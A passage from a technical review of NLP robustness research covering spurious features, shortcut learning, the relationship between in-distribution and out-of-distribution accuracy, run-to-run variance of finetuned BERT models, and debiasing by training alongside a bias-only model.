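Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition treats two different kinds of correlation alike. Suppose reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The sentiment label is counterfactually invariant to the topic, meaning that changing the topic would not change the correct label.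 Eisenstein reserves the causal sense of "spurious" for features like "pizza", which predict the label even though the label is invariant to them.

The distinction matters for unseen domains because, Eisenstein argues, the frequencies of topics and phrases change more readily between domains than the meanings of words do. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews in the training data are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. A classifier that learns to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review will make errors in a town with the opposite tastes. "Amazing" would cause as many errors only if people there used the word differently.

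He also shows that language could rarely meet the competency assumption. In his toy grammar, a review names a dish, adds "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the sentiment on its own, half of all positive reviews would have to say "wasn't disappointing" and half of all negative ones "wasn't delicious". Even then, changing "wasn't" to "was" would reverse the sentiment. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label. "Pizza", for example, can predict the label without affecting it. Working out which words affect the label requires knowledge of the task as well as the data.

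### Words that a classifier needs but cannot trust alone

Negation in NLI fits neither of Eisenstein's examples neatly. "Not" predicts contradiction partly because of crowdworkers' habits, but a classifier that ignored it would misread many sentences. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such words from irrelevant ones with two probabilities:

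- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS) for the label, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes "not" spurious even though it is necessary. They admit that a strict reading would make nearly every feature spurious, since context can modify almost anything. In practice, a classifier goes wrong when it relies on "not" and ignores the words that combine with it.

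Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient, which complicates the evidence from HANS. A test that keeps the overlap but changes the label must introduce something else, and HANS introduces constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with the non-entailments in MNLI's own development data that have more than 80% of the hypothesis words in the premise. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the HANS non-entailments and 93.6% on the MNLI ones. BERT-base scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MNLI. Both models can therefore reject many pairs with high overlap. They seem to rely on overlap mainly when they cannot handle the grammar, so a low score on HANS reflects unfamiliar constructions as well as a shortcut.

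Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped even without a spurious correlation. They trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high overlap, balanced so that overlap carried no information about the label, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did poorly, especially on entailments. When they instead grouped the pairs by an irrelevant feature, whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", accuracy hardly differed between the groups. They attribute the drop to the different skills that the two levels of overlap require. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world.

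### What perfect balance would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset until no single word predicts a label would still leave spurious features in it. For example, a training set could consist of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A classifier can still memorise the word pairs, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

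If researchers also balanced the pairs, so that each of those four phrases was equally common with both labels, the data would no longer contain any information about what the phrases mean. In general, once researchers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, a classifier has nothing left to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset is desirable, because readers depend on defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so readers assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. But a classifier may apply a default with too much confidence. They gave a RoBERTa-large model finetuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which leaves open whether the writer was pleased. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a classifier that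 can abstain in such cases. They make an exception for social biases, which they want to keep models from learning.

### Does the text cause the label?

Even when researchers agree that a feature is irrelevant, the right way to check for it depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

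f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. For example, Z could be a film's genre. Nobody can observe the same review written about a different genre, so the definition is not directly testable, but it has consequences that ordinary data can reveal.

When a classifier predicts a star rating from a review, the label comes first, because the reviewer's opinion causes the text. An invariant predictor's outputs must then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. They can still differ between genres overall, since fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings. When a classifier predicts how many readers will find a review helpful, the text causes the label. If the only non-causal link between genre and the votes is a common cause, the outputs must be independent of genre across all reviews. The two conditions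 generally conflict, so a check designed for one kind of data can be wrong for the other. Veitch and colleagues treat MNLI like the star ratings, because crowdworkers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to match it.

Veitch and colleagues also showed that BERT, finetuned in the standard way, relies on such a cue. They trained it to predict whether readers found Amazon clothing reviews helpful, and set the cut-off for "helpful" so that the label matched the review's sentiment (helpful for positive, unhelpful for negative) only 30% of the time. The classifier could therefore gain accuracy by treating negative reviews as helpful. As they raised the share of matches in the test data, eventually reversing the association, accuracy fell, and at 80% it was worse than chance. The experiment doesn't measure how common such cues are, because the researchers created the association themselves.

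### A model with two kinds of cue

A small calculation shows why training would favour a cue like this. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and each cue points to one of them in every example. A spurious cue is right 95% of the time in the source domain and 50% in the target. A core cue is right 85% of the time in both. The cues' errors are independent given the label.

When the two cues disagree in the source, the spurious one is right with probability (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85), or 77%, so the most accurate rule there is to always follow the spurious cue. That rule scores 95% in the source but 50% in the target, where the core cue alone would score 85%. The core cue affects the classifier's confidence, which is 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they don't, but it never changes the predicted label.

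Now add a second core cue that is also right 85% of the time. Two core cues that agree now outweigh the spurious one, so the best source rule is a majority vote. Its accuracy in the source is

0.95 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.05 × 0.85² = 96.5%.

In the target domain, 0.95 and 0.05 both become 0.5, so accuracy is 85%. Accuracy now drops by 11.5 points from source to target instead of 45, even though the spurious cue is as strong as before.

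| Core cues | Best rule in the source | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy using core cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Follow the spurious cue | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| Two | Majority vote | 96.5% | 85% | 85% |
| Three | Follow the spurious cue unless all three core cues oppose it | 97.8% | 80.5% | 93.9% |

The third row shows that adding core cues can raise accuracy in the source but lower it in the target. With three core cues, the spurious cue and one core cue together outweigh the other two, so the best source rule overrides the spurious cue less often.

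Training works as intended in all of these cases, because plain finetuning minimises average loss on the source, and a perfect learner with unlimited source data would learn the same rules. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured how much in-distribution accuracy is lost by giving up such a cue. They planted cues in three datasets by three mechanisms, and compared plain training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises reliance on cues whose strength varies between parts of the training data. Plain training was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate in-distribution in all nine cases. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so full finetuning could give different figures.

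### Minority examples

In the model, the spurious cue is wrong for 5% of the source examples, called the minority examples. The best source rule gets all of them wrong when there is one core cue, but gets 72% of them right when there are two. However, a learner can discover that the spurious cue sometimes needs overriding only if the training data include minority examples. Without them, the spurious cue is always right, so following it is a perfect source rule however many core cues there are, and accuracy in the target falls back to 50%.

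Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, ran much the same experiment on real classifiers. They started from the fact that pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining. One possible reason is that varied pretraining text prepares a model for patterns missing from the finetuning data, but the finetuning data did contain some examples of these patterns. MNLI's training data has 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues reported 261, so the two teams evidently counted differently.) QQP has 247 pairs of questions that contain exactly the same words but are not paraphrases.

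The table shows accuracy after finetuning on MNLI or QQP, averaged over five training runs. PAWS here means the 677 pairs made from QQP questions.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
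| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

To test whether the gains on HANS came from minority examples, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment examples from the MNLI training data, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm.

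This is strong evidence that pretrained models need some counterexamples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 727 pairs. Removing 6.4% of MNLI takes out about 25,000 pairs, most of which have only partial overlap, and makes overlap a better predictor of entailment among the pairs that remain.

In their paraphrase experiment, Tu and colleagues finetuned BERT-base on QQP together with SNLI, MNLI and HANS, which raised its accuracy on PAWS to 45.9%. When they removed 228 non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from QQP's 364,000 training pairs, accuracy on PAWS fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP was 91.3% in all three cases, so an ordinary test on QQP would not have detected the effect of removing those pairs.

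The uneven gains on HANS also support this explanation. About 85% of the 727 minority examples contradict the lexical overlap heuristic rather than the two narrower ones. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests that heuristic, compared with 59.1% for the constituent heuristic and 52.7% for the subsequence heuristic.

Models need more minority examples to learn some patterns than others. When Tu and colleagues finetuned models directly on HANS, accuracy soon reached 100%. On PAWS, the models had difficulty reaching 90% even with all 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. This may be why pretraining helped so little on PAWS, even though QQP also contains minority examples.

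Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise better from rare patterns but do not extrapolate to absent ones. Their evidence comes from two challenge sets, each built around a single known shortcut. A natural shift, such as from reviews to tweets, may involve many cues, and nobody has a list of the minority examples that would counter them.

### Easy cues come first

In the model, training favours the spurious cue because it is more accurate in the source domain, but real classifiers also seem to favour cues that are easy to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), a study of image classifiers, describes this bias as learning easier features instead of meaningful ones when the easier ones are enough to classify the training data correctly. In text, detecting that two sentences share words is presumably easier than working out who paid whom.

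The training loss helps to explain why an easy cue can hinder the learning of a harder one. Each example pushes the classifier's scores towards the correct label with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives that label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5 for every example. If the classifier in the two-cue model learns the spurious cue first, it then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 95% of the examples and 0.05 on the rest. The average of 1 − p is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The pressure to learn the core cue has fallen to less than a fifth of its initial strength, and half of it comes from the minority examples.

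Tu and colleagues observed such a delay in BERT-base. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A classifier whose training stopped as soon as in-distribution accuracy levelled off would rely more on word overlap than one trained for longer.

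Simplicity bias could also explain why shared words, a weak cue, had the largest effect on BERT in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on MNLI. But this explanation is circular if a cue is called simple only because a network has learned it. A proper test needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of examples a model needs to learn each pattern in isolation, which Tu and colleagues measured for HANS and PAWS.

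### Shortcut learning as a general account

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They note that comparative psychology, education and linguistics have met related problems, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to both biological and artificial learning systems. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, likewise see traces of shortcut learning in domain shift, vulnerability to adversarial inputs and bias towards majority groups.

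This seems too broad as an explanation of why accuracy drops in a new domain. Yang and colleagues separate features distorted by shortcuts from ordinary variation in the data, such as differences in vocabulary between domains. A classifier that learns from book reviews that "well-written" is praise has learned something true that doesn't help with reviews of radios. If that was its only cue, its accuracy on radios will be about 50%, the same as for a classifier relying on a spurious cue that has stopped working.

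The two cases give different accuracy when the spurious association reverses in the target domain. A classifier that relies on the spurious cue will then score below chance, as BERT did on helpful reviews, while one that only hasn't learned the new words should do no worse than guessing.

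## How well does in-distribution accuracy predict accuracy on unseen data?

A classifier can become more accurate in the source domain by learning more core features or by making fuller use of spurious ones. In the model with two kinds of cue, a second core cue raised accuracy in both domains, but a third lowered it in the target domain. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained many models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

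### A straight line, mostly through images

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, argue that for many shifts the two accuracies rise together along a straight line. Earlier theory gave little reason to expect this. It only limits the difference between a model f's accuracy in the source domain S and in the target domain T by some distance d between the two distributions:

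|acc_S(f) − acc_T(f)| ≤ d(S, T)

If d is 0.4, a model that scores 90% in the source could score anything from 50% to 100% in the target.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and found a strong relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. One of their clearest cases compares accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with accuracy on a second test set that other researchers collected by closely repeating the original procedure. Across 1,060 models, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.5% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Models were less accurate on the second test set, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer or on more source data changed its accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the same line.

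The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The claim is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a + b Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

with the same a and b for every model.

Miller and colleagues prove that a simple kind of data produces such a line. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the classifier is a flat boundary between the clouds. In the target domain, the distance between the centres of the clouds changes by a factor α, the spread of each cloud changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. This random move barely affects accuracy, because in so many dimensions it is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier has learned. The slope b is then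 α/γ, and a is close to zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, models that score 80%, 90% and 99% in the source domain score about 72%, 82% and 95% in the target.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifiers. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the accuracies may no longer follow a line. People who build challenge sets do something similar when they target a weakness they expect models to have, so there is little reason to expect scores on HANS or AdvCivil to follow a line.

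In-distribution accuracy is also a poor predictor under some natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

These 3,000 models all processed images rather than text: photographs, satellite images, pictures from wildlife cameras and computer-generated images of objects. For text, the paper relies on earlier work, chiefly the four new SQuAD test sets of 2020, which two members of the team had helped to build. Models scored lower on the new SQuAD tests than on the original, but their original scores still predicted their new ones almost perfectly.

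### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran a similar analysis entirely on text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They took more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion weights, and adapted nearly all of them to SQuAD. They then compared each model's F1 on SQuAD with its average F1 on 15 other question answering datasets, including the four from 2020, using the logit scale, which is close to the probit.

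Models finetuned in the ordinary way on all of SQuAD followed a single trend between in-distribution performance and performance on unseen data, whatever their architecture. Awadalla and colleagues measured how far above that trend each model performed on unseen data, which they call effective robustness. Among finetuned BERT and GPT-2 models, effective robustness was not strongly related to model size.

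This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that larger models had smaller drops, although the two results seem to conflict. A larger model usually has higher ID accuracy, which puts it further up the line, and the drop in points can shrink near the top. In the example with a slope of 0.7, a model that scores 80% in the source loses 8 points and one that scores 99% loses 4. Both models are exactly on the line, so neither has any effective robustness.

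Models given few or no SQuAD examples were often more accurate on the other datasets than the trend would predict. The best finetuned model beat the best in-context learning model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. The trend therefore applies to one way of training, and models adapted in other ways can depart from it.

Averaging over 15 datasets also makes the trend look tidier than it may be for individual shifts. A model that is unusually good at trivia questions and unusually bad at medical ones will still fall near the trend line, because the two differences cancel out in the average.

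### Bends, V-shapes and a falling line

Yuan and colleagues studied each shift in BOSS separately. To get classifiers with a wide range of ID accuracy, they varied the size of the pretrained model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of weights that finetuning could change. They found several patterns and suggested an explanation for each.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | Suggested explanation |
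|---|---|---|
| Straight rising line | Sentiment; Civil Comments to Implicit Hate and ToxiGen | Knowledge of the task carries over to new sources |
| Rising line that becomes steeper at a turning point | Question answering | Models learn spurious features first and the task itself later |
| V-shape, in which OOD accuracy falls and then rises | NLI | Models first get better at a distracting task, such as detecting shared words, and later learn to ignore it |
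| Falling line | Civil Comments to AdvCivil | Models rely more and more on spurious features, which the adversarial edits remove |

Some independent evidence supports the idea that classifiers learn spurious features first. Tu and colleagues saw BERT's accuracy on HANS keep rising long after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. But Yuan and colleagues did not check which features their classifiers used before and after a turning point, so their explanations remain conjectures. The patterns are also less distinct than they appear in the table. For sentiment, the smallest model's results follow a flatter line than the larger models' results. This looks much like a bend, though Yuan and colleagues count it as a straight line. They also removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines.

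The bend in question answering could come from the choice of scale. Yuan and colleagues plotted ordinary percentages, on which a straight probit line is curved. Take a line with a slope of 1 that passes through their model's scores of 93 on SQuAD and 51 on AdvQA:

| Score on SQuAD | Score on AdvQA |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 80 | 27 |
| 93 | 51 |

Each extra point on SQuAD brings about 0.4 points on AdvQA when the SQuAD score is between 40 and 60, and about 1.8 points when it is between 80 and 93. The relation between the two scores is the same throughout, even though progress looks slow at first and then fast. Awadalla and colleagues also used SQuAD as the source, and found an approximately straight line after changing the scale.

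Changing the scale can't make a falling line rise, so the other two patterns need a different explanation. In NLI, the V-shape from MNLI to ANLI is shallow, with ANLI accuracy staying between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected by chance. ANLI's writers tried to fool a model, so a classifier that has learned roughly the same things as that model may well score below chance. The fall and rise could therefore be real, but they occur among classifiers that can barely do the task.

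The negative relationship between accuracy on Civil Comments and accuracy on AdvCivil may owe more to label proportions than to spurious features. Yuan and colleagues also tested larger models without finetuning them. T0-3B, a relative of T5, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. If about 10% of the Civil Comments test set and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic, a classifier that calls every text toxic would score about the same as T0-3B, and one that calls every text benign would score about the same as LLaMA-7B.

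Suppose that is right, and that a classifier labels a randomly chosen share t of all inputs "toxic" and the rest "benign". Its accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8t on Civil Comments and 0.2 + 0.6t on AdvCivil. As t falls, accuracy rises on Civil Comments and falls on AdvCivil, so plotting one against the other gives a straight, falling line, even though the classifier uses no features of the text. The same calculation gives a rising line for Implicit Hate, where T0-3B's score of 38.5% suggests that most texts are benign.

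Label proportions can't explain all of the results. The finetuned T5 scored 88.6% on Civil Comments and 50.7% on AdvCivil, while a classifier that answered at random but matched T5's score on Civil Comments would get about 21% on AdvCivil. But label proportions could explain much of the slope. To rule this out, Yuan and colleagues would need to plot accuracy separately for toxic and benign texts.

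ID and OOD accuracy can in principle be negatively correlated even without such an imbalance. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong training labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. Spurious features can have the same effect. Sanyal and colleagues prove when these conditions lead to a large OOD error for a linear classifier.

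### One hundred BERTs with the same score

The classifiers in all of these plots differ widely in ID accuracy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) compared classifiers with almost the same ID accuracy. They finetuned BERT Base on MNLI 100 times with the same data, settings and pretrained weights, varying only the random starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples.

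| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS non-entailments for the lexical overlap heuristic | 5% | 55% |
| Those in which the hypothesis swaps subject and object | 0% | 66.2% |

On MNLI, the 100 runs had similar overall accuracy, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly, and all 100 labeled 526 incorrectly. But they differed widely on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. Some runs never labeled these pairs correctly, while others did so about two-thirds of the time.

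The MNLI score doesn't help distinguish these runs because so few MNLI pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. If such pairs are as rare in the development set as in the training data, the development set has about seven. A classifier that got half of them right would score about 0.03 points higher than one that got none right.

The range on HANS is wide partly because its pairs come from templates, so a classifier that learns to handle one construction improves on every pair that uses it. Miller and colleagues found in an image experiment that filling a test set with variants of a few examples made out-of-distribution accuracy vary much more. Accuracy on a varied collection of tweets would probably vary less between runs. Even within HANS, the runs were reasonably consistent on the other five groups of pairs.

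Small differences in ID accuracy between runs can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test error across 1,000 finetuning runs of BERT Base on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, but estimates that it would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were just 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT Large, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited examples was 2.08 points, so more of the variation between its runs was real.

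### What the training data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Miller and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models with similar ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ID data but behave differently elsewhere. ID accuracy doesn't distinguish these classifiers, so which one training produces depends on arbitrary details such as the order of the examples.

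Underspecification is a different explanation from the two-cue model, in which the spurious cue was more accurate in the source. Here, a classifier that uses grammar and one that counts shared words have practically the same ID accuracy, so the shortcut brings no advantage in the source, and some runs avoid it by luck. If a shortcut raises ID accuracy, removing it lowers ID accuracy, but when the two classifiers score the same, a remedy such as adding a few informative examples can in principle favor the one that uses grammar without that loss.

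Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found signs that such runs fall into separate groups. Their method is to blend two finetuned classifiers with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from the first classifier to the second, and the researchers measure the loss at points along the way. If the loss stays low, the two classifiers lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. A rise in the middle means that a barrier separates them.

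Juneja and colleagues found loss barriers between some pairs of classifiers finetuned from the same pretrained model. Researchers had expected such classifiers to share a loss basin. The barriers appeared in all three tasks tested: NLI on MNLI, paraphrase on QQP, and grammaticality. Within each task, the classifiers formed clusters that generalised in different ways. On MNLI, when the domain changed, classifiers in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in another used rules about syntax.

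*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing the hundred BERTs by their scores on the lexical overlap part of HANS gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by basin. So the range from 5% to 55% seems to reflect at least two kinds of solution, and an average over runs may not describe any of them well.

McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that the loss surface probably has many low points that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach, and that reducing the variation might require models with stronger biases. The basins fit this account, but they don't explain why a particular order of examples leads to one basin rather than the other. Classifiers in the better basin also still follow heuristics, so they have not fully learned grammar.

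### Does success on one unseen dataset carry over to another?

If in-distribution accuracy can't identify the classifiers that generalise well, accuracy on one unseen dataset might identify those that do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with two families of language models, OPT (2022) and OLMo 2 (2024), with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They finetuned each model on SNLI or MNLI and evaluated it on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after finetuning on SNLI.

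| Dataset | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Boglioni and colleagues removed all the neutral examples, partly because the datasets define that label differently, so random guessing would score 50%. OPT-30B classified 86.0% of the MNLI pairs correctly but did no better than chance on PAWS. Which model appears to generalise better also depends on the dataset. OPT-30B is 16 points ahead of OLMo2-32B on SciTail but 20 points behind it on PAWS.

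Simply correlating scores on two unseen datasets would say little about this, because both tend to rise as a model learns the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during finetuning. For each unseen dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on d from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint t is the difference between the real accuracy and the prediction:

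residual(t, d) = accuracy(t, d) − f_d(ID accuracy at t)

Suppose a checkpoint scores 90% on SNLI, and the curves predict 57% on HANS and 52% on PAWS for that score. If its actual scores are 62% and 48%, its residuals are +5 and −4. Boglioni and colleagues calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of unseen datasets. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that do better than predicted on one dataset tend to do so on the other.

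The correlations between datasets followed no stable pattern. A pair with a strong positive correlation for one model could have a negative correlation for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and finetuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference overall. OPT's accuracy on unseen datasets also fluctuated during finetuning, while OLMo 2's was fairly steady.

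The experiment's main results come from finetuning on only 128 examples, with three runs per model, and it covers only NLI. So few examples made the results erratic. OLMo2-13B averaged only 61.2% on MNLI after finetuning on MNLI, so it had hardly learned the task. OLMo2-32B, also finetuned on MNLI, averaged 81.8% on SNLI, but with a spread of 24.8 points between runs.

Noise may therefore explain part of the lack of a pattern. OPT's accuracy on WNLI, PAWS and ANLI stayed close to 50% at every size, and the correlation between a model's residuals on two datasets means little when the model is guessing on both. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test data. Classifiers finetuned on hundreds of thousands of examples might behave more consistently, and testing this would require repeating the analysis with the full training sets.

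### One cause and one test set

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent tendency for checkpoints that did better than their ID accuracy predicted on one of HANS, PAWS and ANLI to do so on the others. If a single fault caused most of the drop, there should be such a tendency. For example, if classifiers with equal ID accuracy differed mainly in how much they relied on superficial cues, a checkpoint that relied on them less than usual would do better than expected on all three test sets, because such cues tend to fail on all of them. Given the noise, the result is only weak evidence against a single cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that classifiers have one general level of robustness that any difficult test would reveal.

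The straight line in question answering also limits how much differences between models can explain. If finetuned models with the same SQuAD score have nearly the same average score on other datasets, then differences in how much they use spurious features can't affect that average much. A shortcut that all the models share could still lower all of their scores on those datasets, as could a harder test or words that none of them learned in finetuning.

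Miller and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities for images. They took models trained on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, and tested them on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These models lost less accuracy on the newer test set than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the source. But they still lost some, so the newer test set is probably also a little harder for current methods. For text, the target drop that Calderon and colleagues measured serves a similar purpose.

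The results from the hundred BERTs, by contrast, show that shortcuts can greatly affect accuracy when a test concentrates on constructions that are rare in the finetuning data. Spurious features may therefore explain much of the difference in accuracy between two runs on HANS, but very little of the difference between two models on questions about newspaper articles.

If a paper compares one run of a new training method with one run of plain finetuning on HANS, a difference of 40 points on the lexical overlap pairs could be due to chance, since two runs of plain finetuning can differ by more than that. Repeating the runs would show whether the difference is due to chance, but not whether the method helps on other unseen datasets. For example, a method that makes classifiers more sensitive to word order may not improve their accuracy on legal contracts.

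*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that researchers can no longer learn much about out-of-distribution robustness from some popular pairs of training and test data, although contrast sets still expose serious weaknesses. It also warns that some robustness evaluations are fragile.

Miller and colleagues recommend plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for a new method alongside many ordinary models. A method that raises both scores along the line formed by the ordinary models is useful, but a larger pretrained model might have done the same. Only a method that lifts classifiers above that line improves OOD accuracy by more than their ID accuracy would predict.

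## Does removing spurious features close the gap?

If spurious features cause most of the drop, a training method that stops a classifier from using them should raise its accuracy on tweets and legal contracts as well as on HANS. If the method helps only on HANS, the classifier did rely on a spurious feature, but that explains little of the loss elsewhere. If the method helps nowhere, the result is harder to interpret, because the classifier may still be using the feature. The most informative experiments therefore also check whether it is.

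### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed much the same method at about the same time. Both teams first train a bias-only model, which receives only features that they suspect of being spurious, such as the words that a premise and a hypothesis share. They freeze this model and train the main model alongside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

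p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_bias(y | x)

The sign ∝ means that the products must still be divided by their sum so that they add up to one. Training reduces the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model's weights. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the true label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the bias-only model gives the true label 0.1, the loss is 2.303. In plain finetuning, the loss would be 0.693 in both cases. The main model therefore learns little from examples that the shortcut already gets right and much more from the minority examples.

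Learning the same shortcut also does not lower the main model's training loss. If the cue is right in 90% of the training examples, the average loss is 0.325 while the main model gives both labels equal probability. If the main model also follows the cue, with a probability of 0.9, the combined prediction becomes overconfident. It gives the true label a probability of 0.988 when the cue is right and 0.012 when the cue is wrong, and the average loss rises to 0.452. In plain finetuning, following the cue would have lowered the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325.

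He et al. considered removing suspect features from the text, but the words that make up a cue, such as "not", often carry meaning that the classifier needs.

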